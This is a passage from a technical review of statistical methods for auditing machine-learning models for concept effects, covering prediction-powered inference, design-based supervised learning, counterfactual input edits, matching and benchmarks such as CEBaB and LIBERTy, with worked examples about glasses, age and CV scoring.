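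Rounding each predicted probability to yes or no increased the average size of the bias across the trained models. For example, if a model gives each of ten frames a 30% probability of grooming, the expected number of grooming frames is three, but rounding gives zero.

Cadei and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which videos to label. When few videos had labels, choosing them at random gave estimates closer to the reference than choosing them by batch or by position under the camera. But even with random choice, the 200 most accurate models were biased on average. The researchers used the random labels only to train the models, not to correct the resulting estimate.

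Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, show that a machine-labelled outcome gives a valid effect estimate if the prediction errors average to zero within every combination of treatment and adjustment variables. A model can be accurate overall and still fail this condition. Checking it requires correct labels from the population under study, and anyone who has such labels for a random sample can use them to remove the error directly.

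### Correcting machine labels with a random hand-labelled sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a correction that needs no assumption about how the labelling model works. As *PERRY* (2025) sets it out, the estimator has a term for the predictions on a large unlabelled set and a term that uses a small labelled set to remove their bias. For the share of photos that show glasses, with machine label M and correct hand label C,

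estimated share = average of M over N machine-labelled photos + average of (C − M) over n hand-labelled photos

If the two sets are separate random samples, the variance is

Var(M)/N + Var(C − M)/n

With hand labels alone it would be Var(C)/n. The correction therefore gains precision when the machine errors vary less than the concept itself.

An effect takes one more step, because the machine labels the concept and the auditor wants a difference in Y. That difference depends on only three averages:

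difference = E[CY]/E[C] − (E[Y] − E[CY])/(1 − E[C])

The auditor knows Y for every photo and can correct the other two averages in the same way as the share. If there are confounders, she makes the corrections separately for each of their values and then averages the results.

The labelling model that misses glasses in dim photos marks 45% of 10,000 photos as "glasses". People also label a separate random sample of 500 machine-labelled photos by hand. In a typical sample, they find glasses in 25 photos where the model missed them, which adds 25/500 = 0.05 and brings the share to the correct 0.50. All 25 photos score 0.2, so the average of C × Y rises from 0.19 to 0.20. The overall average score is 0.40, which leaves 0.20 for photos with no glasses. The estimated difference is then 0.20/0.50 − 0.20/0.50 = 0, the true effect.

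| Labels used | Estimate, on average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 0.040 | ±0.008 |
| 500 hand labels alone | 0.000 | ±0.035 |
| Both, with the correction | 0.000 | ±0.017 |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. The corrected estimate has half the margin of error of an estimate from the hand labels alone. Matching that precision without the correction would take about four times as many hand labels.

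Poor machine labels make the corrected share less precise. If errors in both directions were equally common and glasses appeared in half the photos, the corrected share would be less precise than an estimate from the hand labels alone once the error rate passed about 24%. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. One way to do so is to multiply M by a weight in both terms. A weight of 0 leaves just the hand labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator.

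*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model making the predictions must not be trained on the hand labels used to correct them, a condition that is easy to break. Such a model would make fewer errors on the hand-labelled photos than on others, so the correction would be too small. An auditor with few hand labels can split them into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) develops this idea. In its experiments on estimating an average, the method did better than using half of the hand labels for training and the other half for correction.

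Design-based supervised learning rests on the same idea but lets the auditor choose some examples for hand labelling more often than others. Let π be the probability, which she sets, of hand-labelling a given photo, and let R be 1 if she does label it and 0 otherwise. For each photo she computes

M × Y + (R/π) × (C × Y − M × Y)

R equals 1 with probability π, so R/π averages 1 and the expression averages C × Y, however inaccurate M is. If π is 1/20, each error she finds counts 20 times, to account for errors in the photos that nobody checked. π can vary between photos, as long as it is never zero. For example, she could hand-label half of the photos whose machine labels are uncertain and a twentieth of the rest.

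*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 text-labelling tasks with language models as labellers. Bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. That version handles a machine-labelled outcome in a regression, but audits usually treat the concept as an explanatory variable. Egami and Shin (2026) give a version for machine-labelled explanatory variables in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. They correct the equations that define the regression coefficients rather than the labels.

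Both methods assume that the hand labels are correct, which the disagreements in CelebA make doubtful. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary annotators label a random sample and an expert decide the labels for a random part of it. They then apply the same correction twice, using the expert's labels to correct for errors in the annotators' labels, and the annotators' labels to correct for errors in the machine's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the annotators' labels carried useful information. The expert must also review some cases on which the annotators agree, because they may agree on a wrong answer. Even then, the method defines the correct label as the one the expert's protocol would give.

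### Several imperfect labels and no hand labels

Sometimes no one can supply labels that deserve to count as correct. The main proposal of Egami and Shin is for this situation. It uses at least three imperfect sets of labels for the same concept, for example from three different language models. (Proxies for a confounder that nobody recorded raise further problems.)

Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, such as yes-yes-no. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how common the concept is, each labeller's rate of "yes" when it is present, and each labeller's rate of "yes" when it is absent. The auditor can solve for all seven under these conditions:

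- Among examples with the same true value and the same recorded features, the labellers' errors are independent of one another. The features can include the outcome and a numerical summary of the text.
- Each labeller's rate of "yes" differs between examples with the concept and examples without it.
- The concept is sometimes present and sometimes absent at every value of those features.
- The auditor knows at least one labeller whose rate of "yes" is higher when the concept is present. Without this, "present" and "absent" could trade places.

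Once she knows the rates, she can rescale each label so that it is right on average:

(label − rate of "yes" when absent) / (rate of "yes" when present − rate of "yes" when absent)

If a model labels 90% of examples with the concept "yes" and 20% of examples without it "yes", rescaling turns a "yes" into 1.14 and a "no" into −0.29. The rescaled labels average 1 over examples with the concept and 0 over examples without it. Egami and Shin combine them so that small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel.

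The first test of the method used 12,973 political advertisements with labels simulated to have independent errors. The 95% confidence intervals from a majority vote of three labels contained the true coefficient in only 1.8% of 500 runs, compared with 94.8% for intervals from the method.

The new method did less well with real labels. A test on 1,412 online complaints in China used three sets of labels from language models to estimate how accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing related to whether a complaint was reported upward. Expert labels on every complaint gave a coefficient of −1.039. Used separately, the three sets of model labels gave coefficients from −1.869 to −0.388. The new method gave −0.844, and design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.279. Over repeated resampling, however, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert value 86.2% of the time,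 compared with 98.1% for design-based supervised learning.

The independence condition is the likely weak point, since language models often make the same mistakes. With exactly three labellers, there is no general way to check it from the data. A fourth labeller leaves six restrictions to test at each value of the features, but passing the test does not prove independence. Egami and Shin advise collecting some correct labels when the condition is in serious doubt. For most audits of photos or CVs, where a person can look at a few hundred examples, collecting them from the start is the better choice.

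Missing and machine-made labels are therefore the one gap in the data that an auditor can close through the design of the audit. She chooses examples at random with known probabilities, labels them by hand, and uses those labels to correct the estimate. This does not help with concepts that nobody thought to label. In the original photo collection, even perfect glasses labels on all 10,000 photos would not remove the bias from age. Once the auditor suspects age, she could label it by hand on 500 randomly chosen photos, and the same kind of correction would work.

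## Does editing the input and querying the model again avoid the problem?

Editing an input and running the model on it again removes the confounding if the edit is perfect and the target is the model's own output. No editing tool is perfect, so the auditor replaces assumptions about the dataset with assumptions about the edits. These are easier to check because she can compare the two versions of an input side by side. For some concepts, though, nobody can say what the right edit would be.

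### Why a perfect edit removes confounding

Take the face classifier whose score is 0.10 + 0.05 × glasses + 0.40 × older age. Photos with glasses scored 0.25 higher than photos without, mostly because older people wear glasses more often. Suppose the auditor instead makes a second version of each photo that differs only in the glasses, and subtracts one score from the other. In the notation of the bias formula, where U is the unrecorded concept,

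score with glasses − score without = (a + b + gU) − (a + gU) = b

The face has the same age in both versions, so gU cancels, even if nobody has labelled age or thought of it. Lighting and pose cancel in the same way. The average difference over all the photos is 0.05, which is the causal concept effect.

The auditor needs a score for both the original and the edited input, so edits seldom help with recorded outcomes. New people can sometimes judge the edited input, as raters did for the CEBaB restaurant reviews. Even with perfect edits, the result depends on the population. If glasses add a further 0.10 on older faces, the effect is 0.095 in this collection but would be 0.05 in photos of young students.

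### What the edit has to get right

With an imperfect edit the bias formula applies again, but the gap in U now comes from the editing tool. Suppose the tool tends to age the faces it adds glasses to, so that the share of older-looking faces is 10 percentage points higher in the versions with glasses. Then

estimated effect = 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.09

An estimate from edits therefore needs three things to be true.

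- The edit changes the concept wherever it appears. If a random fifth of the edits leave the glasses as they were, the estimate shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04.
- The edit changes nothing that should stay fixed. For a direct effect that includes the mediators, while for a total effect the mediators should change as they naturally would.
- The edited input resembles what the model would meet in use. A model's response to smeared pixels or a self-contradictory CV says little about how it treats real applicants.

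Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, checked their edits for much the same properties. They had GPT-4o rewrite two sets of multiple-choice questions, one designed to reveal social bias and one from medical licensing exams, and read 50 rewrites from each set. They found errors in three of the social bias rewrites (6%) and five of the medical ones (10%). With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 17% and 22%.

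One question described a Black man and a White woman, and the edit was supposed to swap their races. GPT-4o swapped their genders as well, so any change in the answer would mix the effects of race and gender. Another edit deleted the word "man" from a patient's description but left "he" further down. A third deleted the ultrasound finding of a mass but left the later question about which cells the mass came from.

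A low error rate does not guarantee a small bias. If 6% of edits went wrong and each wrong edit raised the score by 0.40, the bias would be 0.024, about half the effect of glasses. An auditor who reads a sample of pairs should therefore count the errors and note whether each one is likely to raise or lower the output.

### Concepts with no single right edit

An auditor measuring the effect of race on a CV score could change the applicant's stated race, the applicant's name, or the name together with the school, neighbourhood and memberships. Each edit may shift the score by a different amount, and none is the uniquely correct way to measure "the effect of race". Race influences where people live, which schools they attend and how employers have treated them. Whether the effect should include those influences depends on what the auditor counts as discrimination, which can't be determined from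 data.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, regard some ambiguity in any causal question as unavoidable. They studied reward models, which score the quality of a language model's responses, and used another language model to rewrite the responses. An instruction to make a response "more helpful" leaves the concept vague. Asking for more relevant information as well makes the concept narrower and clearer, and changes which effect the estimate measures.

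An audit can handle race the same way, by naming the edit in the finding. For example, it could report that replacing a name common among White applicants with one common among Black applicants lowered the score by 0.03, which another auditor can check. If several reasonable edits give different answers, the report should include all the results.

Mutually exclusive concepts raise a smaller version of this problem. A person who is no longer blond must have another hair colour or no hair. Suppose a classifier scores a face 0.60 with blond hair, 0.55 with brown and 0.30 with grey. Removing "blond" lowers the score by 0.05 or 0.30, depending on the replacement. For concepts with many values, Goyal and colleagues weight every alternative equally, which gives a drop of 0.175 here. If brown hair is nine times as common as grey, weighting by frequency gives a drop of 0.075. The auditor can avoid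 choosing weights by reporting each contrast separately.

Some edits remove a concept instead of replacing it. A patient can lack a headache, but a person in a CV has no equivalent "absence of gender". Toker and colleagues therefore limited one method, which erases concepts from a model's internal representations, to their disease data.

Removing a concept and replacing it can also measure different effects. Matton and colleagues used a social-bias question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the models were asked which man was incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that they couldn't tell. When an edit removed all mention of wealth, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help. When the edit swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as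 likely to pick that man, who was now the rich one. The removal probably measures how much mentioning wealth triggers the models' safety training. The swap measures how the models treat rich and poor people, so an auditor looking for unequal treatment needs to use the swap.

Removing a concept fails altogether when the model can infer it from the rest of the text. In a medical question about a young woman with anorexia, deleting the diagnosis barely changed any model's answers, although all the models cited it in their explanations. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could infer the diagnosis from her refusal of meals and her belief that she was fat. So when removing a concept yields an estimated effect near zero, that is weak evidence that the concept does not matter.

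### Editing images with a generative model

Goyal and colleagues made an early attempt at automatic edits with a conditional variational autoencoder, or VAE. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then builds an image from the code, a class label and a concept label. They used it in two ways:

1. Draw a random code, generate one image with the concept and one without it, and compare the classifier's outputs.
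2. Compress a real image, rebuild it with the concept label flipped, and compare the classifier's output for the rebuilt image with its output for the original.

They tested each on the red and green bars and on photos of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The table's second column gives the share of each class that had the concept (a red bar or the pasted object).

| Images | Share with the concept | True CaCE | Generated pairs | Edited real images | Plain difference |
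|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The generated pairs gave estimates close to the true effect every time. Edits of real images, which an auditor would usually prefer because they concern real inputs, missed about half the effect at 99% to 1% and nearly all of it in the second row. This is probably because the code for a real image still contains some information about the concept, so flipping the label changes too little.

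A VAE can also learn confounding. Goyal and colleagues warn that one trained on street scenes may add a car when it is used to add a bicycle. They suggest two checks. In one, the auditor treats the class label itself as the concept, and the estimated effect should be large. In the other, she assigns a meaningless label at random, and the estimated effect should be close to zero. On coloured digits, it was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both does not prove it right. The checks do not depend on how the editor works, so they also suit newer image editors.

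### Text edits by people and by language models

People can edit text well. For the CEBaB restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues had five other workers label each aspect of every edited text, and the majority label matched the value the editor intended in 99% of cases. Even for short reviews with four concepts, this took many paid workers, so most audits will use a language model instead.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, put the causal graph into the prompt by telling the language model which concept to change, which confounders to hold fixed and, optionally, which mediators may change. They prove that such edits rank the effects of two concepts correctly on average, whereas a method that uses only observed correlations can fail to do so. The proof assumes that the audited model's average output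 on the edited texts equals its average output under the true intervention, which an auditor still has to establish.

Language models tend to fix other flaws in the text they rewrite. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of both changes. To address this, they rewrite the text twice, restoring the concept's original value in the second rewrite, and compare the two rewrites.

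The same trick works for photos. Suppose glasses add 0.05 to the score, and an image editor sharpens every photo it edits, which adds another 0.03. A younger face without glasses scores 0.10. After the editor adds glasses, the face scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.18, which suggests an effect of 0.08. After the editor removes the glasses again, the photo is still sharp and scores 0.13. The difference between the two edited versions is 0.05, the correct effect.

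Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite works, on average, under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the concept. In their experiments it recovered the true effects, while estimates from single rewrites picked up spurious associations.

The assumption about direction matters most for an audit. Suppose the editor makes a face look older when it adds glasses and younger when it removes them, moving the score by 0.03 each time. The two edited versions then score 0.18 and 0.10, and the estimate is 0.08 again. An editor trained on photos in which glasses and age go together could easily behave like this. Rewriting twice removes the effect of changes the editor makes in every rewrite, but the estimate still includes the effect of traits, such as age, that the editor changes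 along with the concept.

### From edited questions to an effect estimate

Models that answer in words add noise of their own, because the same question can get different answers. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question and defined the effect of a concept as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, averaged over the edits:

effect = Σ over answers of P(edited) × ln[P(edited) / P(original)]

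Their opening example asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman, candidate B, 74% of the time. With the genders swapped, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. The divergence is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

GPT-3.5's explanations never mentioned gender in either version, so asking a model for its reasons is no substitute for editing the input.

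The divergence has no sign, so a model that favored the man, choosing him 74% and 70% of the time, would also get 0.42. The change in selection probability is more useful for an audit. Candidate A's chance of selection rose from 26% to 70% when A became the woman and B the man.

With 50 answers per version and a choice near 50/50, the margin of error on the change for a single question is about 20 percentage points. Matton and colleagues reduce it with a Bayesian hierarchical model fitted to all the questions together. It assumes that concepts of the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size throughout the dataset, though the direction can vary. Each question's estimate moves towards the typical size for its category, and noisier estimates move further. This suits an auditor looking for a pattern across many questions. It could also shrink a large effect in only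 one of them, so she should collect more answers to any question that looks unusual.

### Matching to real examples

Matching avoids editing by comparing real inputs. For each input, the auditor finds another that has the other value of the concept and is otherwise as similar as possible, then subtracts the outputs. But the two inputs also differ in everything the matching ignored, so unrecorded confounders bias the estimate again. In the photo collection, pairing faces with and without glasses while ignoring age again gives a difference of 0.25. Matching is a form of adjustment and needs the same assumptions.

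Methods differ mainly in how they measure similarity. The simplest predicts the labels of all the concepts and looks for an example with the same labels for every concept except the one under study. Others compare numerical summaries of the whole text, produced by either a general-purpose language model or one trained to predict the outcome. Gat and colleagues trained a model specifically for matching, using ChatGPT's edits as examples of good matches.

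The main advantage of matching is that real texts are plentiful. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) got 19,684 training pairs from the human edits in CEBaB and 74,574 by pairing texts that agreed on the other concepts. An auditor can also average over several matches. Using ten matches instead of one reduced the error of every matching method that Gat and colleagues tested.

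### Simple matching on CEBaB

Benchmarks with reference effects make it possible to compare these methods. Abraham and colleagues take pairs of reviews that differ in one aspect, such as the service, and run the audited model on both. The output is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. They then compare the actual change in this list with the change that a method predicted:

ICaCE-error = average over pairs of distance(actual change, predicted change)

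They use three distances. Suppose the edit moves 0.4 of the probability from one star to five stars, and a method predicts a move of 0.2. The cosine distance measures only the difference in direction and is 0. The norm difference measures only the difference in size and is 0.28. The straight-line distance reflects both and is also 0.28. If the method instead predicted a move of 0.4 in the opposite direction, the norm difference would be 0, the cosine distance would be 2, its maximum, and the straight-line distance would be 1.13.

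Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a baseline, the simplest kind of matching. In the main test, on a BERT model, matching best captured both the direction and the size of the effects. Four of the six methods, including TCAV, did not equal the best result on any of the distances. The two that did so on at least one were the S-learner, the regression on concept labels described earlier, and INLP, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation.

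Part of the gap arises because matching and the S-learner used predicted labels for all four aspects and information about which change they were supposed to predict, while TCAV, INLP and two of the other methods had neither. Even so, a published method that performs worse than a few lines of matching code is hard to defend as the main evidence in an audit.

Gat and colleagues then tested language-model edits on CEBaB. Averaged over five audited models and the three distances, the error was 0.30 when the ChatGPT prompt included examples and 0.32 when it did not. The error was 0.52 for their specially trained matching model, 0.58 for simple matching with a single match, and 0.66 for picking a review at random from those with the right value of the concept.

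### LIBERTy reverses the ranking

In CEBaB, the reference effects come from what crowdworkers imagined a diner would have written. Toker and colleagues wanted reference effects that followed from a known causal model, so they built LIBERTy, which has three artificial datasets. One contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts violence at work. Another contains medical forum posts, from which a model predicts a disease. The third contains the CV-style statements discussed earlier.

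To make each text, they draw the concept values from a set of equations with random terms, pick a persona and a template at random, and have GPT-4o write the text from all of these. To make the counterfactual version, they keep the random terms, persona and template, change one concept, recompute every concept downstream of it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice so that it cannot add other differences. The three test sets contain 3,247 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

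They used these pairs to test eight explanation methods on five audited models. Three (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) were trained on the artificial texts, and two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) were used without training. Toker and colleagues report the error distance, which averages CEBaB's three distances, and order-faithfulness, which is how often a method matches the reference on which of two concept changes moves an output class further up.

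The next table shows their averages beside the CEBaB results from Gat and colleagues. The figures can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the columns differ in texts, audited models and number of matches.

| Method | CEBaB error | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model edits | 0.30–0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
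| Matching on general text similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the outcome | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Language-model edits fell from first place to last in this table. (Toker and colleagues tried concept erasure only on the disease data, where its error was 0.65.) An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what random guessing would give if no two effects were tied. Matching with a trained encoder rose from no better than random on CEBaB to the best on LIBERTy.

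The winning average error of 0.34 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, and one of the five audited models is a DeBERTa trained for the same task. The error was 0.16 for that model, but 0.39 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The next-best method had an error of 0.52 on GPT-4o, so most of the advantage disappears for the kind of commercial model that auditors often face.

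Toker and colleagues also used the methods to rank concepts by overall importance. They show the top three for one model on each dataset, and no method identified all of the true top three on every dataset. Matching with the trained encoder found all three for DeBERTa on the disease data. For GPT-4o on the CVs, the true top three were work experience, education and race. Trained matching replaced race with age, and language-model edits replaced it with socioeconomic status. An auditor who used either list to decide what to investigate would have left out race.

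### Why language-model edits led on one benchmark and trailed on the other

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were produced. The CEBaB workers made only the requested changes, and a language model does much the same with a short review. A good score on CEBaB therefore shows that the model edits like a person. In LIBERTy, the reference text follows from the equations, which the editing model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) never saw.

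In one example from the nurse data, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. In the published equations, ignoring rounding to whole categories, being male directly raises the violence score by 0.50. It also adds 0.25 through the department and subtracts about 0.10 through the nurse's licence and seniority, for a total of about 0.65. An editor that changes only the gender captures the 0.50. To capture the rest, it would have to guess the rules the researchers invented for how gender affects the nurse's other attributes.

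The two benchmarks therefore test estimates of different effects. CEBaB's reference values are close to direct effects, with everything else in the text held fixed, while LIBERTy's are total effects. An auditor asking whether a tool reacts to the name on an otherwise unchanged CV wants the direct effect, so the poor LIBERTy score for language-model edits matters less for her purpose. If she wants the total effect, she should not rely on a language model to guess how the mediators respond.

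A comparison of prompts on the CV data supports the same conclusion. Toker and colleagues chose a prompt that fixed the confounders and let the mediators vary, which they describe as the best of four. But in their own figures, a prompt that fixed every other concept did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. Letting Gemini adjust the mediators seems to have made the estimates slightly worse, even though the target was the total effect.

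The comparison may also reflect differences in writing style, because GPT-4o wrote the original texts and Gemini edited them. Reber and colleagues remove this kind of side effect by rewriting twice.

### What a benchmark score supports in an audit

Toker and colleagues argue that their equations need not resemble the real world, because the aim is to explain the model. That is right for the reference effects, since the effect of race on GPT-4o's output for these CVs does not depend on how real careers work. But a method's accuracy also depends on the texts, on how strongly the concepts are associated and on which labels are missing. These all change from one dataset to the next, and the trained encoder's move from random to best shows how much they can matter.

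Matching also faces easier conditions in LIBERTy than in a real audit. Every concept in the benchmark's equations is recorded, and the persona and template are random, so nothing unrecorded is linked to the concept under study. A good LIBERTy score therefore does not show that matching works when a confounder is unrecorded. Edits would keep such a confounder fixed, but the benchmark does not measure this advantage. The experiment that hid one or two of CEBaB's four concepts is closer to a real audit.

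The artificial texts also sometimes lack the concept values they were meant to contain. Human readers could find or infer 100% of the intended values in the disease posts but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues think that GPT-4o tends to leave out socially sensitive details. Employment audits are meant to test the effect of those details, which cannot affect a model's output if they are missing from the text.

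An auditor has good reason to drop a method that scores poorly on a benchmark with the right target quantity. If the method scores well, she can try it on the audit's own data. She could have people edit a few hundred of the CVs by hand, following a written definition of the change, and check whether the method's effect estimates for those CVs are similar to the ones from the hand edits. If the two disagree, she can read the pairs where they differ most to see which edit or match went wrong.

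## Can the missing confounder be recovered from the image or text itself?

A missing confounder can sometimes be recovered from the image or text, but only under assumptions that nobody can confirm from the images or texts alone. The face collection has no age labels, but age is visible in the photos. An auditor could therefore train a network to turn each photo into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and adjust for those numbers instead of age. In principle, this also adjusts for confounders that nobody thought to name. However, the photos also show the glasses, and adjusting for a representation that contains the glasses can make the estimate worse than not adjusting at all.

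### What the representation must keep and leave out

The auditor puts the representation, Z, into the adjustment formula in place of the confounder. Proxy recovery is the assumption that Z carries enough information about the confounder for the formula to give the causal concept effect. For glasses, this assumption requires the following.

- Z captures the confounder. Take photos with the same Z and the same recorded confounders. The scores these faces would get with glasses on must be the same, on average, for those that wear glasses and those that don't, and likewise for the scores they would get with glasses off.
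- Z leaves out the concept and its consequences. It may help to predict glasses only as far as the confounders do.
- Z preserves overlap. Every value of Z occurs both with and without glasses.

Z can encode age with any values that keep older and younger faces apart. If the network gives every older face a 7 and every younger face a −2, the formula sorts the photos into the same two groups and returns the correct 0.05. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, rely on this when they estimate how far reporting practices distort the recorded losses from disasters. Their network learns hidden factors only up to simple recodings, which leave the adjustment unchanged. But their proof treats the learned factors as observed, so it assumes that recovery succeeds.

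But if Z put a tenth of the older faces and a tenth of the younger ones in the wrong group, the estimate would be 0.137, the same as with the error-prone age labels described earlier.

Adjusting for a consequence of the concept removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Suppose glasses raise the score only through reflections on the lenses, which appear in 80% of the photos with glasses and add 0.0625 each time. The average effect is still 0.05. If Z records age and reflections, photos with reflections cannot be matched to photos without glasses, so the estimate relies on the remaining photos. Glasses make no difference to the score in those photos, so the estimate is zero.

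A trace of the glasses in Z is less harmful if it does not affect the score. Suppose Z holds age plus a copy of the glasses label that is wrong for a random 1% of photos. The estimate is still 0.05 on average, but nearly all the useful comparisons now involve the few photos where the copy is wrong. If the scores also vary for unrelated reasons, the confidence interval becomes more than four times as wide.

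### Ordinary image encoders contain the concept

The obvious source for Z is an encoder, a network already trained to summarise images. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, show why this can go wrong. They wanted to know whether the skin tone of the person in an Instagram post affects the number of likes. They could not edit a past post and measure its likes again under the same conditions, so they had to adjust for the rest of the photo.

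They used double machine learning, a common way to adjust for many variables at once. One model predicts the outcome from Z, another predicts the concept from Z, and the estimate relates what the two models leave unexplained:

effect = Σ (C − Ĉ)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (C − Ĉ)²

where Ĉ and Ŷ are the predictions. If Z contains the concept, Ĉ is almost equal to C for every photo, and the formula divides one tiny number by another. Liu and colleagues call the problem visual treatment leakage and define it as any information in Z about the concept beyond what the true confounders supply. They expect it from every standard encoder, because skin tone is visually prominent and nothing in the usual training separates it from lighting or composition.

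Their remedy, DICE-DML, uses edited photos to mark out what Z should drop.

1. Make a copy of each photo in which the skin tone falls on the other side of the line between lighter and darker. (Liu and colleagues did this by shifting colours, which is cheaper than a neural deepfake.)
2. Encode both versions and subtract. Whatever they share, such as the background, cancels.
3. Train a second network to tell from the difference which version has the darker skin, and train the encoder to make that network fail.
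4. Take the direction in which the two representations still differ, and remove 95% of each representation's component along it.

The encoder also has to predict the outcome, which is meant to keep the confounders in.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues extracted features from real photos with ResNet, a widely used encoder, and generated outcomes from a formula with a known effect. They tried seven effects between −0.30 and 0.30 standard deviations, running 20 simulations of 50,000 photos for each.

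| Adjusted for | Average bias | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.067 | 0.168 |
| ResNet features | 0.115 | 0.317 |
| DICE-DML representation | 0.051 | 0.052 |

Adjusting for the ResNet features was worse than not adjusting. However, Liu and colleagues had added skin-tone information to those features, at a strength they chose, so the table does not show how much of this information ordinary encoders leak.

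Nearly all the error that remains in DICE-DML is bias, which more photos would not reduce. The error was close to zero when the true effect was zero. If it grows in proportion to the effect, an average error of 0.051 over these seven values means the estimates are off by about 30% of the true effect. Such estimates would be good enough to avoid wrongly flagging a harmless system, but a poor basis for stating the size of a real effect.

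Another reason for caution is that the distance between the two versions' representations, which was supposed to measure how much of the concept was still in Z, did not track the accuracy of the estimate. The typical error was 0.050 without steps 3 and 4, and 0.042 with step 3 alone. Adding step 4 cut the distance from 3.57 to 0.87, but the error was almost unchanged at 0.043.

Liu and colleagues then analyzed 232,089 real posts. Without adjustment, darker skin was associated with 74 more likes. Adjusting for the ResNet features gave an estimate of 1,455 fewer likes, and DICE-DML gave 522 fewer, with a 95% interval from 1,070 fewer to 26 more. They reject the ResNet estimate because those features predicted likes no better than the overall average did, with an R² (the share of the variation in likes that the predictions explain) of −0.003, against 0.626 for DICE-DML. Part of this difference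 arises because they trained the DICE-DML encoder, but not ResNet, to predict likes. Features unrelated to likes would also have an R² near zero, with or without a leak.

Nobody knows the true effect on these posts. Liu and colleagues list posting strategy, the make-up of the followers and the platform's algorithms as possible remaining confounders. A network cannot recover a confounder that the photo does not show, however well it separates skin tone from background.

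For audits of a classifier's own output, DICE-DML is a detour, because the auditor can run the classifier on the edited pairs directly.

Entanglement can also arise on the concept side, when an auditor has no label for the concept and uses the whole text in its place. Corcoll, Vlontzos and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive representations of high-dimensional, structured treatments*, give the example of a product review whose tone affects sales but whose style does not. If the writer's liking for the company affects tone, style and sales, a model of the full text may attribute the effect of liking to style. They argue that the estimate is unbiased only if the representation of the text excludes aspects that have no effect. Their linear counterexample holds exactly only when liking fully determines style. If style also varies independently, an ordinary regression with enough data will give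 it no weight. The risk is greater with flexible networks and small samples.

### Taking the recorded concepts out of the text features

Gao and Chen designed MCCE, the missingness-aware causal concept explainer, for texts in which some concepts have no labels. It removes the recorded concepts from the text's features by simple algebra. Let C be a table with a row for each text and a column for each recorded concept, plus a column of ones. Let H be a table of numerical features computed from the same texts. The matrix

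P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

turns H into PH, the best linear prediction of the features from the recorded concepts. What is left over is

R = (I − P)H

where I is the identity matrix. Gao and Chen treat the columns of R as pseudo-concepts that stand in for the missing ones, and fit a linear model of the audited model's output to C and R together.

The pseudo-concepts look like a way to reduce the confounding from the missing concepts, but in ordinary least squares they cannot do so. The coefficients β on the recorded concepts and γ on the pseudo-concepts must satisfy

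CᵀCβ + CᵀRγ = CᵀY

The projection makes R orthogonal to C, so CᵀR is zero and the middle term disappears. That leaves β = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀY, the same estimate the auditor would get without pseudo-concepts. This is true for any H, however informative, so any bias from the hidden concepts remains in β.

The glasses show how odd the result can be. Suppose H is age itself, so that recovery is perfect. Older faces make up 70% of the photos with glasses and 20% of those without, so the pseudo-concept is age minus 0.70 or age minus 0.20. The regression gives

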